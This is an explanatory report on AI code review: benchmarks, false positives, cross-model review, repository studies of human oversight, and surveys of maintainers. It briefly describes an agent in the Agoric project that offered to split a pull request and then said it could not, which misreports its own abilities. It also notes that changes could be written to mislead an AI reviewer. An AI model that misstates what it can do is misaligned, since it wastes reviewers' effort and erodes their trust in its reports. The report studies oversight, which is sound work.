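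### The missing false-positive rate

CRBugBench measures whether a review included the known bug, but not whether its other findings were false positives. On bugs that people caught before the merge, Opus 5 wrote 5.8 findings per review, so nearly five of them didn't match the known bug. Those could be real bugs that nobody had recorded, trivial complaints or mistakes.

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the share of these bugs that appeared in the top five findings rose by 20 points, but the share ranked first rose by only three, and the number of findings nearly tripled. Much of the improvement therefore came with more comments for a maintainer to check. The gain is clearer for bugs found after the merge, where the share ranked first rose by nine points.

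A prompt asking for more comprehensive reviews also helped most of the models find more bugs at little extra cost. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to criticize correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A model's benchmark score rises with every additional bug it finds and doesn't fall when it wastes a maintainer's time, so the prompts that produce the most false alarms could score best.

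*Helpful or Harmful?* describes a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers tried an AI security tool on their companies' code. The developers found only 18% of its alerts useful without significant problems. The tool used GPT-4 and an older model, so this figure doesn't apply to current AI reviewers.

False positives do more damage if the AI also rewrites the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 116 programming-contest problems and another review each solution and return a final version, without running the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed solutions by Claude Opus 4.7, it fixed three failing solutions and broke 13 working ones. A project that sends an AI reviewer's findings straight to a coding agent runs a similar risk, although its CI would catch some of the damage.

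### Whether AI authors and AI reviewers miss the same faults

A lights-off project would need an AI reviewer that catches the AI author's mistakes. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author, its approval is weak evidence that the code is correct. Xiang and colleagues compared reviews by the model that wrote the code with reviews by a different model.

| Author | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
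|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own failures, so a model can fix many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired a few more of them, but it was also better at programming, so its advantage may have nothing to do with being a different model. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures, but ten is too few to conclude much. The results also may not apply to pull requests, because contest problems come with complete instructions, whereas the author of a pull request may have misunderstood what the program should do.

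Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from a different model. The test used 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude plus one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so here too the benefit may have come from a better reviewer. Song could not verify the original records of Claude's reviews and excluded one set of uncertain origin.

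Planted errors also can't fully answer the question, because a model may easily spot an error that someone inserted into its code and still repeat a misunderstanding of its own. CRBugBench uses real bugs, and on these, combining reviews from different models was no better than combining reviews from one. The top five findings from three combined GPT-5.6 Sol reviews included 68.0% of the bugs caught before the code was merged and 53.6% of those found later. Combining reviews from three different models gave 66.8% and 52.8%. However, the bugs came from pull requests dating back to 2015, so people presumably wrote many of them. The comparison shows that different AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, but not that they share the mistakes of an AI author.

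Similar evidence comes from studies that did not test code review directly. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI-written tests reflected the error patterns of the model that generated them, while people's errors were more varied. If a coding agent writes both a fix and its test, CI may therefore pass a wrong fix because the test contains the same mistake.

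An AI reviewer can also adopt a mistake from the author's explanation. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. A coding agent that misunderstands all-day events would probably repeat the misunderstanding in its code, comments and description, and an AI reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation. Someone could also deliberately write a change to mislead an AI reviewer in this way.

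A person can read the same misleading description and make the same mistake. But a maintainer may also know things from outside the pull request, such as a user's complaint about missing birthdays. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than AI at catching problems that make code harder to maintain, while AI was better at catching reliability problems and severe bugs.

### Changes that might not need a human reviewer

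Yang and colleagues would let AI review run without a person only for narrow changes that could do little harm. For anything consequential, they recommend using AI reviewers to widen the search for bugs while an accountable person makes the final decision. This is close to Fedora's rule, but they base the limit on the bugs AI still misses and expect it to change as models improve.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that GPT-4o was right only 68.5% of the time when judging whether code worked. It proposed a different division of work, in which an AI would review every change and a person would decide which ones also needed human review. If that person chose only the changes that the AI had criticized, faulty changes that the AI had not criticized would get no human review.

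Projects can't use CRBugBench to determine which changes are safe to leave to AI. Every task in it contains a bug, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary small changes are faulty or how much harm a missed fault would do. The size of a change is a poor guide on its own. AI reviewers do better on smaller changes, but after adjusting for size and other differences, their odds of catching a bug are about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. The four-line calendar fix is small, but it is also a bug fix, and finding its fault requires knowledge from outside the code.

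Yang and colleagues advise projects to build a similar benchmark from their own past bugs and rerun it as models change. A project with a long history could then learn, for example, that its AI reviewer catches nearly every known fault in the manual's formatting code but few in the date calculations. A small library might have too few recorded bugs for a reliable answer.

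## What repository records show

Experiments on code review usually involve a few dozen people working on code that researchers chose. GitHub's public records cover millions of real pull requests, including their comments and approvals, so researchers can use the records to study how people treat AI-written code in their own projects. The records are weaker evidence of whether the person who approved a change evaluated it.

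### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The sample came from AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests that identifies which ones agents wrote. In the sample, 61.4% of pull requests had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8% had comments only from AI reviewers and 10.1% had comments only from people.

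These figures partly reflect which projects use coding agents. For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues looked at repositories where the dataset contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, same repositories | Human-written, same repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
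| Reviewed by AI only (share of reviewed) | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed by people only (share of reviewed) | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by both (share of reviewed) | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Any human participation (share of all) | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in about 30% of both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The main difference is that people reviewed human-written changes without an AI reviewer about three times as often as agent-written ones. This comparison gives no sign that people ignore agents' changes more than each other's. But more than half of the reviewed human-written pull requests also had comments only from AI, so a project worried about AI replacing human reviewers has reason to look at all its changes, not just those from agents.

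Much of the 61.4% comes from repositories outside the comparison, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Some of these repositories may be small projects where one person directs the agent and merges its work, with nobody else to review it.

The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and it does not separate merged pull requests from those that maintainers rejected or left open. A maintainer who closes a worthless pull request without comment has done what a human in the loop is supposed to do by keeping it out of the project. Projects may be rejecting more changes to save time. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below what the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

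Duma and colleagues also count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. If a reviewer studies the calendar fix for ten minutes and clicks Approve without commenting, the fix counts as unreviewed, but it would count as reviewed if someone typed "lgtm" (looks good to me) without opening the code. An "unreviewed" change could therefore comply with a rule like Godot's, which requires a person to review and approve every pull request but not to comment on it.

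### What people wrote in their reviews

Comments can show more about a reviewer's role than a count of reviews can. People wrote 11,118 of the 39,122 review comments on the full set of agent-written pull requests, and Duma and colleagues sorted these into three categories:

- **Instructions to an agent (28.4%):** for example, telling an AI tool to fix a formatting error.
- **Automation (7.1%):** mostly commands to CI and other automatic systems.
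- **Human review (64.5%):** everything else.

In the repositories with both kinds of pull request, 25.9% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written changes. These instructions may vary in how much judgment they show. Someone who tells an agent to handle all-day events correctly has probably understood the calendar fix, but a person asking it to repair a failed CI check may have read only the error message.

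The "human review" category is also broad, covering both detailed criticism of a design and comments like "lgtm," "thanks" and "done." Duma and colleagues tried to separate comments that evaluated the code from those that just moved the work along, but merged the two groups because the people labeling them often disagreed. Their sorting rules put 96.5% of 800 sampled comments in the right category, but that figure does not measure how many "human review" comments evaluated the code at all.

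Even on this generous definition, the totals work out to about 43 "human review" comments per 100 agent-written pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human-written ones. People took part in both about equally often, but more of what they wrote to agents was instructions. If agents mostly handle simpler tasks, their changes may also have needed less discussion.

How much human attention a change gets may depend on whose name is on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separated pull requests written entirely by AI from those that people wrote with AI's help. Only 1.3% of the AI-only pull requests received no comment or review from project contributors, but most of those that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. One explanation the study offers is that people used AI mainly for easy tasks. Another possibility is that reviewers are wary of an agent's account but trust a colleague who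 used the same tool. Neither the 1.3% nor Duma and colleagues' 61.4% should serve as a general rate for unreviewed AI code, because such rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes and what it counts as a review.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied AI-generated pull requests that received no comments or discussion in popular Python projects. Projects merged them even though they made the code substantially more complex and added problems that automatic quality checkers could detect. Maintainers may have approved the changes without really reviewing them, or they may have read the code and decided that a useful feature was worth some untidiness. The study calls for further work on why projects accepted these changes.

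### Steady review rates and fewer comments per line

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes testing whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. The study looked for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents it could detect came into use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

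In this study, a merged pull request counts as reviewed if a person other than the author submitted a formal GitHub review within eight weeks. An approval without a comment therefore counts, although it would not in Duma and colleagues' study.

| | No detected AI, early 2024 | No detected AI, June 2026 | Detected AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, all pull requests weighted equally | 77% | 79% | 71% |
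| Human review, repositories weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The lines and comments per pull request are averages calculated from the study's published totals. The comment count includes only comments attached to particular lines of code.

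People reviewed close to 80% of the changes with no detected AI throughout the period. The rate for AI changes was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of core contributors. Suppose a library with 30 core contributors merges 100 AI changes and people review 80 of them, while a one-person project merges 25 and nobody reviews any. The review rate is 64% if every change counts equally, but 77% if the projects are weighted by their core contributors. The gap therefore seems to come from projects with few core contributors that merge a lot of AI code, rather than from a general habit of skipping review when AI wrote the code.

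The steady rate leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" and defined them by volume, without checking whether they used AI. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their changes reviewed by a person fell from about half to about a fifth in June 2026. This decline was smaller in repositories active throughout the study. With these accounts included, human review of all merged changes fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 68% in June 2026. A project could therefore keep reviewing most contributors' changes as usual while a few very busy accounts add a growing amount of code that nobody else has reviewed.

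The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, it was 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI changes and 46% for other changes. The decline was similar in the 332 repositories active in every quarter, so new repositories joining the data do not explain it.

This is what one would expect if reviewers were paying less attention to each line. Regular contributors submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, and reviewers may not have had three times as long to read it. The steady review rate offers little reassurance because it also counts nominal approvals.

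But comments per line could fall even if reviewers paid just as much attention. For changes without detected AI, comments per pull request fell by only about 24%, so most of the decline in comments per line came from larger pull requests. The line counts include automatically generated files and copies of other projects' code, which reviewers may reasonably skip. One comment can also question the design of a whole change, however long the change is.

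Reviewers may also have less to comment on. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out a missing check, a person doesn't need to repeat it, and an author who used AI to review the code may have fixed the problem before anyone else saw it. The count also leaves out any summary a reviewer writes at the top of a review, even if it explains a serious objection.

The timing is uncertain too. Bodkin and colleagues have only one quarter of data from before October 2025, and the rate for changes without detected AI had already fallen 28% by then. That rate may have been falling before coding agents arrived. Data going back several years would show whether the decline sped up when agents came into use.

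### Longer conversations about AI-written code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found evidence that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. They studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations started by a person had 11.8% more comments on average if an agent had written the code.

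The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase adds about one comment for every five conversations. The total also includes the agent's own replies, and in two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, discussion with the agent continued after the reviewer's opening remarks. Only 6,519 of the conversations in the study involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

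Some of the additional discussion was about the agent instead of the code. In one pull request for the Agoric project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then said it could not create pull requests. The conversation lasted 16 turns, and the reviewer eventually asked the agent to say beforehand when it could not do something. The reviewer was clearly paying attention, but spent much of the effort finding out what the agent could do.

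Requests to explain the purpose or design of a change also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Reviewers may have found agents' changes easier to follow, or seen little point in asking an agent about its reasons. If they stop asking and don't find the answers elsewhere, the project loses some of the shared knowledge that code review is meant to spread.

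Conversations can be longer even when there are fewer comments per line. A reviewer might comment on fewer places in a large change but need more messages to resolve each problem. Zhong and colleagues studied only conversations, so their results don't cover changes that people approved without starting one.

### Whether people follow AI reviewers' suggestions

Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. This suggests that people do not routinely accept what AI reviewers tell them.

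People had good reasons for rejecting many of the AI's suggestions. One study examined 383 suggestions that had received a reply but were not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of them, the developer fixed the problem another way in 24.0%, and the change was unnecessary in 16.4%. In these cases, someone had evidently compared the AI's advice with the code.

However, between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the AI's first comment. The records don't show whether a developer read the comment and saw that it was wrong, or had stopped reading AI comments because so many were false positives.

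A low adoption rate also does not rule out automation bias. A maintainer might reject ten poor suggestions from Copilot, then approve the faulty calendar fix because Copilot found nothing wrong with it. The rejections would appear in the data as ten independent judgments, but the mistake would not affect the adoption rate because Copilot made no suggestion about the fix.

The author also usually decides whether to adopt a suggestion, so the adoption rate reflects authors' decisions more than those of the people who approve changes. Sometimes the author and reviewer are the same agent, as in 94% of the 928 conversations the study found in which an AI reviewed agent-written code.

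### Silent approvals at one company

The clearest record of people approving more changes with fewer comments comes from a medium-sized software company rather than an open-source project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

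By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues also separated human reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, a distinction missing from Duma and colleagues' counts and Bodkin and colleagues' review rate. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%, so silent approvals grew from just over half of human reviews to about 70%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. This fits the prediction that people with too many changes to review will approve some without forming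 a judgment, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading.

Other results suggest that people did scrutinize AI-written code. Changes that the company labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and they don't show whether anyone still understands the code. Developers may also have given AI the safer tasks.

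The company's figures do not represent open-source projects. It paid for AI tools without spending limits, managers had a public target to meet, and late in the study it began letting automatic systems approve some changes without human review. Open-source volunteers have no such target and can leave a pull request waiting for months, but they receive changes from strangers, which a company's reviewers rarely do. Human review can drop when a workplace demands more code than its reviewers can handle, as it did at this company, but the study does not show how common this is elsewhere.

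### What the logs miss

Repository records don't show when someone reads code without commenting. Rahman and colleagues point out that they also give researchers limited access to criteria that reviewers never write down. Experienced maintainers may leave especially few traces, because they can often check familiar code without asking anything.

People also discuss changes outside GitHub. Two maintainers might settle the design of a fix in a chat or video call, then one opens the pull request and the other approves it at once. The public record would show no discussion, so the fix would appear to have been approved without any thought. Linux kernel developers do most of their reviewing by email, so a study that looked only at GitHub would miss almost all of it.

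When AI use is not disclosed, researchers may count AI-written changes as human-written. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), many agents change code under the developer's own identity and leave no distinguishing mark. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026, but they call this a minimum. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, for example, leaves no such traces by default, and the common practice of combining a pull request's commits into one when merging can erase the traces that other tools leave.

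Disclosure rates are even lower in some fields. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects. In 2026, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests at the median quantum project and 4.56% at the median other project. All eight of the other projects asked for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects did, so the difference may reflect the projects' rules more than their use of AI. A high rate can also come mostly from one person. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

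Missing disclosures can hide real differences in how people review human-written and AI-written code. Suppose reviewers comment on 40% of human-written changes and 20% of AI-written ones. If half of the changes that researchers classify as human-written actually came from AI, the measured rate for that group falls to 30%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. Changes with disclosed AI use may also not be typical of AI-written changes, since contributors who follow the disclosure rules may be more careful in other ways.

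Reviewers can also use AI without disclosing it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they count AI-written text as human if someone posts it from a human account. If a reviewer pastes a chatbot's comment into a pull request without checking it, Duma and colleagues would count it as human review, and He and colleagues would count it as a review with a written comment. In both of those studies, a reviewer who read the code carefully and approved it without commenting would appear less involved.

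## What maintainers and reviewers say they do

Repository records don't show what a reviewer did before clicking Approve, but researchers asked reviewers directly in several surveys published in late 2026. The surveys are useful for learning what reviewers worry about and what they expect from contributors, but they are weaker evidence of nominal approval. Reviewers who accept an AI's verdict may not notice that they are doing so, because agreeing with a convincing review feels much like reaching the same view alone. Those who do notice may not admit it, especially if a project's rules or an employer require a real review.

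### Careful authors and poor submissions

The Linux Foundation report *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarizes the foundation's survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Among contributors, 61% said they read AI-assisted code line by line and test it comprehensively before submitting it, and only 5% reported little or no review. Yet maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

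Both results could be accurate, because the first counts people and the second counts pull requests. If 95 careful contributors submit three pull requests each and five careless ones submit 19 each, the careless ones make up 5% of contributors but submit 95 of the 380 pull requests, or 25%.

People who send out changes in bulk without reading them are also unlikely to have answered the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, whose invitation asked for 15 to 20 minutes and offered a discount on the foundation's courses and exams in return. The respondents' projects also seem unusually well organized. About 45% had a policy allowing or banning AI contributions, whereas Hora and colleagues found an AI policy in only about one in eight popular GitHub repositories.

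Some contributors may have described what they are supposed to do rather than what they actually do. Carter reports that 76% of the existing policies make contributors responsible for testing and line-by-line review, so contributors who admit to skipping these steps may be admitting to breaking a rule. The survey didn't ask for names, which should have made people more candid, but anonymity doesn't correct for people who sincerely overestimate how closely they read.

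The maintainers' 25% figure is also uncertain. Carter describes these submissions as low-quality and AI-generated, but Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes them as low quality or AI-generated, which would include good code written by AI and bad code written by people. Maintainers also have to guess which changes involved AI, since about one in five contributors never disclose it.

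In an interview with the technology news site TFiR, Carter, who leads the foundation's research, warned that AI agents now submit answers to open-source surveys and that these answers are unusable.

### How maintainers check what they receive

In the same survey, 77% of maintainers said they used AI tools themselves, for instance to summarize a complicated change, find bugs or look for security holes. When contributors submitted AI-assisted code, some maintainers trusted those they knew, and others read the code. About a quarter had no check in place for such code, according to Help Net Security.

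That last figure does not show what share of maintainers approve AI-written code unread, because a maintainer who reviews every change in the same way might reasonably answer that they have no check for AI-assisted code. Conversely, some of the 77% may accept whatever their tool recommends. The published results include how closely authors say they read their code, but no matching figure for the people who approve it.

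Maintainers of large projects described the conditions that make nominal approval most likely. They now worry more about burnout than about code quality, and 64% said AI-assisted contributions had made review cycles longer. Yet people who use AI estimated that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. Maintainers could save time on each change and still fall behind because more changes arrive. The estimate may also be wrong.

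Developers have misjudged before how much time AI saves them. OSnews' *Study* describes an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own repositories. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. The experiment used older tools, so it doesn't show whether today's AI saves time, but it does show that developers can be wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work. Whether an opinion was one's own is harder to judge than how long a task took.

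### How reviewers use AI at a large company

The most detailed account of reviewers' habits comes from a company rather than an open-source project. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 others there for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study during an internship there.

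The researchers chose most of the interviewees because they reviewed a lot of code. For the survey, they randomly sampled people who had posted at least one comment on the company's code-hosting platform in the previous six weeks. About 9% of those invited responded. The sample excluded developers who had approved changes during those six weeks without posting any comments, a group that is especially relevant to nominal approval.

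Reviewers used AI more to understand changes than to judge them. Of the 996 who described their own use, 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Many had AI draft comments; 46% chose which ones to post, and 39% edited them first. Another 13% had posted AI-written comments by hand without changing them, and researchers studying repositories would count those comments as human-written.

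When an AI tool had commented on a pull request they were reviewing, 89% of reviewers said they had checked whether its comments were valid or relevant, and 4% said they mostly ignored them. The question covered whether people had ever responded in these ways, not how often. Checking the comments also doesn't reveal faults the tool didn't mention.

The survey had separate sections on reviewing in general and on using AI to review, and most respondents saw only one. The table combines answers from both sections.

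| Experience | Share who reported it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| The author did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to | 35% |

The first row is mildly encouraging, because reviewers can only know that the AI missed something important if somebody found it. Many reviewers must therefore look beyond the AI's comments at least sometimes, unless they learned about the missed issues from bugs that appeared after the merge.

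The 46% who worried about relying on AI are harder to interpret. Some may worry because their reviews are shallow and others because they are conscientious, while reviewers who have stopped checking may not worry at all. The share of inadequate reviews could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

Reviewers were also more willing to describe other people's shallow reviews than to admit to their own. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests), and another said that colleagues in a hurry want an approval instead of a review. These speakers aren't incriminating themselves, but they have usually seen only a quick approval and have to guess what the colleague did before it.

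Most respondents thought AI made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who thought it made them worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who thought it made them slower). But those who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with too much to review turn to AI, which would produce this pattern even if the AI helped.

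### No remedy for overreliance

Newman and colleagues report that developers in their study had found useful strategies for every severe problem with AI review except overreliance. To make the AI's findings more accurate, 55% had run several passes or several agents on one change, or seen others do so, and the same share had given the tool instructions specific to their team. About half had encouraged colleagues to engage with AI comments that might otherwise go unanswered.

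The researchers built the survey's list of strategies from the interviews, so respondents could add a remedy that no interviewee had mentioned only by writing it in under "Other." The study may therefore have missed a good one. Still, none of the 24 interviewees, some of whom had built their own review agents, offered a way to use AI heavily without relying on it too much.

The developers mostly described holding back from using AI for review. One had written a review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended every day, because reading changes was their main way of keeping track of the product. Another avoided using AI agents for review because they worried about no longer understanding the code. A third was still working out how to keep understanding both the details and the overall design while an AI explained the changes.

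Some remedies for other problems could make overreliance worse. When a tool produces fewer false positives, reviewers have fewer reminders that it can be wrong. A quarter of those who described their AI use had it rank the parts of a change by priority, which saves time but may lead them to skip the parts ranked last. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that tools that direct people's attention may make them worse at finding faults on their own, as the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggested.

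The most popular way to reduce the general burden of review was to have authors check their own changes first, by hand or with AI. Among respondents who had used or seen strategies other than AI review tools, 27% put this one in their top two. One engineering manager asked the team to run a shared AI review before submitting anything, then ran the same AI again to see whether they had done so. Rerunning the same AI can show that an author skipped the step, but it adds little to the review itself.

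The company's developers also face pressures that volunteers do not. One interviewee mentioned a target of three merged pull requests a week, and several thought performance reviews rewarded output more than careful code review.

### What makes an AI-written change worth reviewing

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries to learn when reviewers think a change deserves their time. The participants all had experience of code review, but their contact with AI-written pull requests varied. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by the same four researchers, also reports on 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so the two papers should count as one survey rather than two that agree.

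Respondents wanted a change to be limited in scope, justified by the project's needs, and supported by more evidence than a successful CI run. They also wanted the contributor to answer questions and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject changes simply because AI had written them. For the calendar fix, the contributor might change only the code that handles missing end times, cite the relevant rule in the calendar standard, and show the result on a real calendar with meetings and birthdays. They would also reply to the reviewer personally and offer to handle any later bug reports.

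A change can be correct and still fail these conditions. If the contributor submits four correct lines with no explanation, the reviewer has to work out which calendar rule applies and how to test it. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt." An unfinished change may be easier to review if its author explains its purpose and which parts are uncertain.

These conditions make the contributor do most of the checking, by explaining and testing the change before a reviewer spends time on it. If the contributor hasn't done so, respondents were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else, examine it with suspicion or reject it. They also suggested rules that would enforce this division of work, such as requiring stronger evidence for risky changes and limiting how many changes enter the review queue. LLVM's golden rule about reviewers' time is based on the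 same reasoning.

Maintainers can't pass all of the work on to contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made fewer than 2% of the commits. Most of these people won't be around to repair their code a year later, so a newcomer's promise to maintain it is worth little, and a project that insists on one may turn away good small fixes. Respondents seemed to recognize part of this problem, since they judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by the reputation on their profiles.

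### What reviewers want before they approve

*Plausible Is Not Enough* compares the standards the same people said they applied to human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence for them.

| Response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Considers their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
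| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The first row comes closest to showing the difference between judgment and nominal approval. A reviewer who reasons through critical cases might ask what the calendar fix does with a meeting, a birthday and an event that crosses midnight. For AI-written changes, respondents put less weight on test coverage, which makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests. They gave more priority to running the code themselves and were more likely to check complicated logic by rewriting part of it.

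If reviewers behave as they say, they hold AI-written code to a stricter standard rather than accepting it automatically. But they apply that standard only when they believe AI wrote the change, so an author who doesn't disclose AI use may get more lenient treatment. The comparison also concerns AI only as an author, and someone who distrusts AI-written code might still trust an AI reviewer's approval of it.

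People may not follow the standards they say they have. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions, some of them wrong, and varied whether the revisions were labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

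The two results don't directly contradict each other, because a short revision in an experiment carries less risk than a pull request to a project one maintains. Self-reports can also understate the effect of an AI label, as the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues suggested.

### A theory of how shallow review could feed itself

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses practitioners' public writing to build a theory of how the causes fit together, which surveys of opinion don't provide. The researchers took this approach after their own repository data proved hard to interpret. In that data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14%, near the usual rate for human-written ones, by early 2026. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that individual reviewers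 approved more and commented less over time.

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes received more independent review than people's if the developer who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counted as the author.

To build the theory, they collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders then labeled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers instructed one coder to be neutral, one to look for ways AI might weaken review, and one to look for ways AI might strengthen it. From these labels the researchers themselves worked out 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, three of which they mark as contested.

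The factors include the amount of code to review, the depth of review, the quality of the code, how well people understand it, and reviewers' skill. In one feedback loop, shallow review erodes reviewers' skill, which makes more shallow review likely even if the number of submissions stops growing. For example, a maintainer of the calendar library who is short of time might let Copilot judge changes to the date code. After a year, the maintainer no longer remembers how all-day events work, so reading the next change takes longer and relying on Copilot is more tempting.

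The cycle could also run the other way, since a maintainer who reads changes closely learns the code and can review the next change faster. The theory's main claim is that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes review, and that AI does not determine it. For example, a project might slow the harmful cycle by having someone who knows the calendar standard read every change to the date code.

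Agarwal and colleagues drew this theory of what practitioners believe from public discussion, and they present it as something for others to test. The 3,100 documents can't show how common shallow review is, because people with strong opinions write more, companies that sell AI reviewers publish many of the articles, and AI may have written some of the text. A hundred posts making the same claim may all come from one popular article, so repetition isn't independent confirmation. The documents are also no better than a survey at revealing lapses people haven't noticed in themselves.

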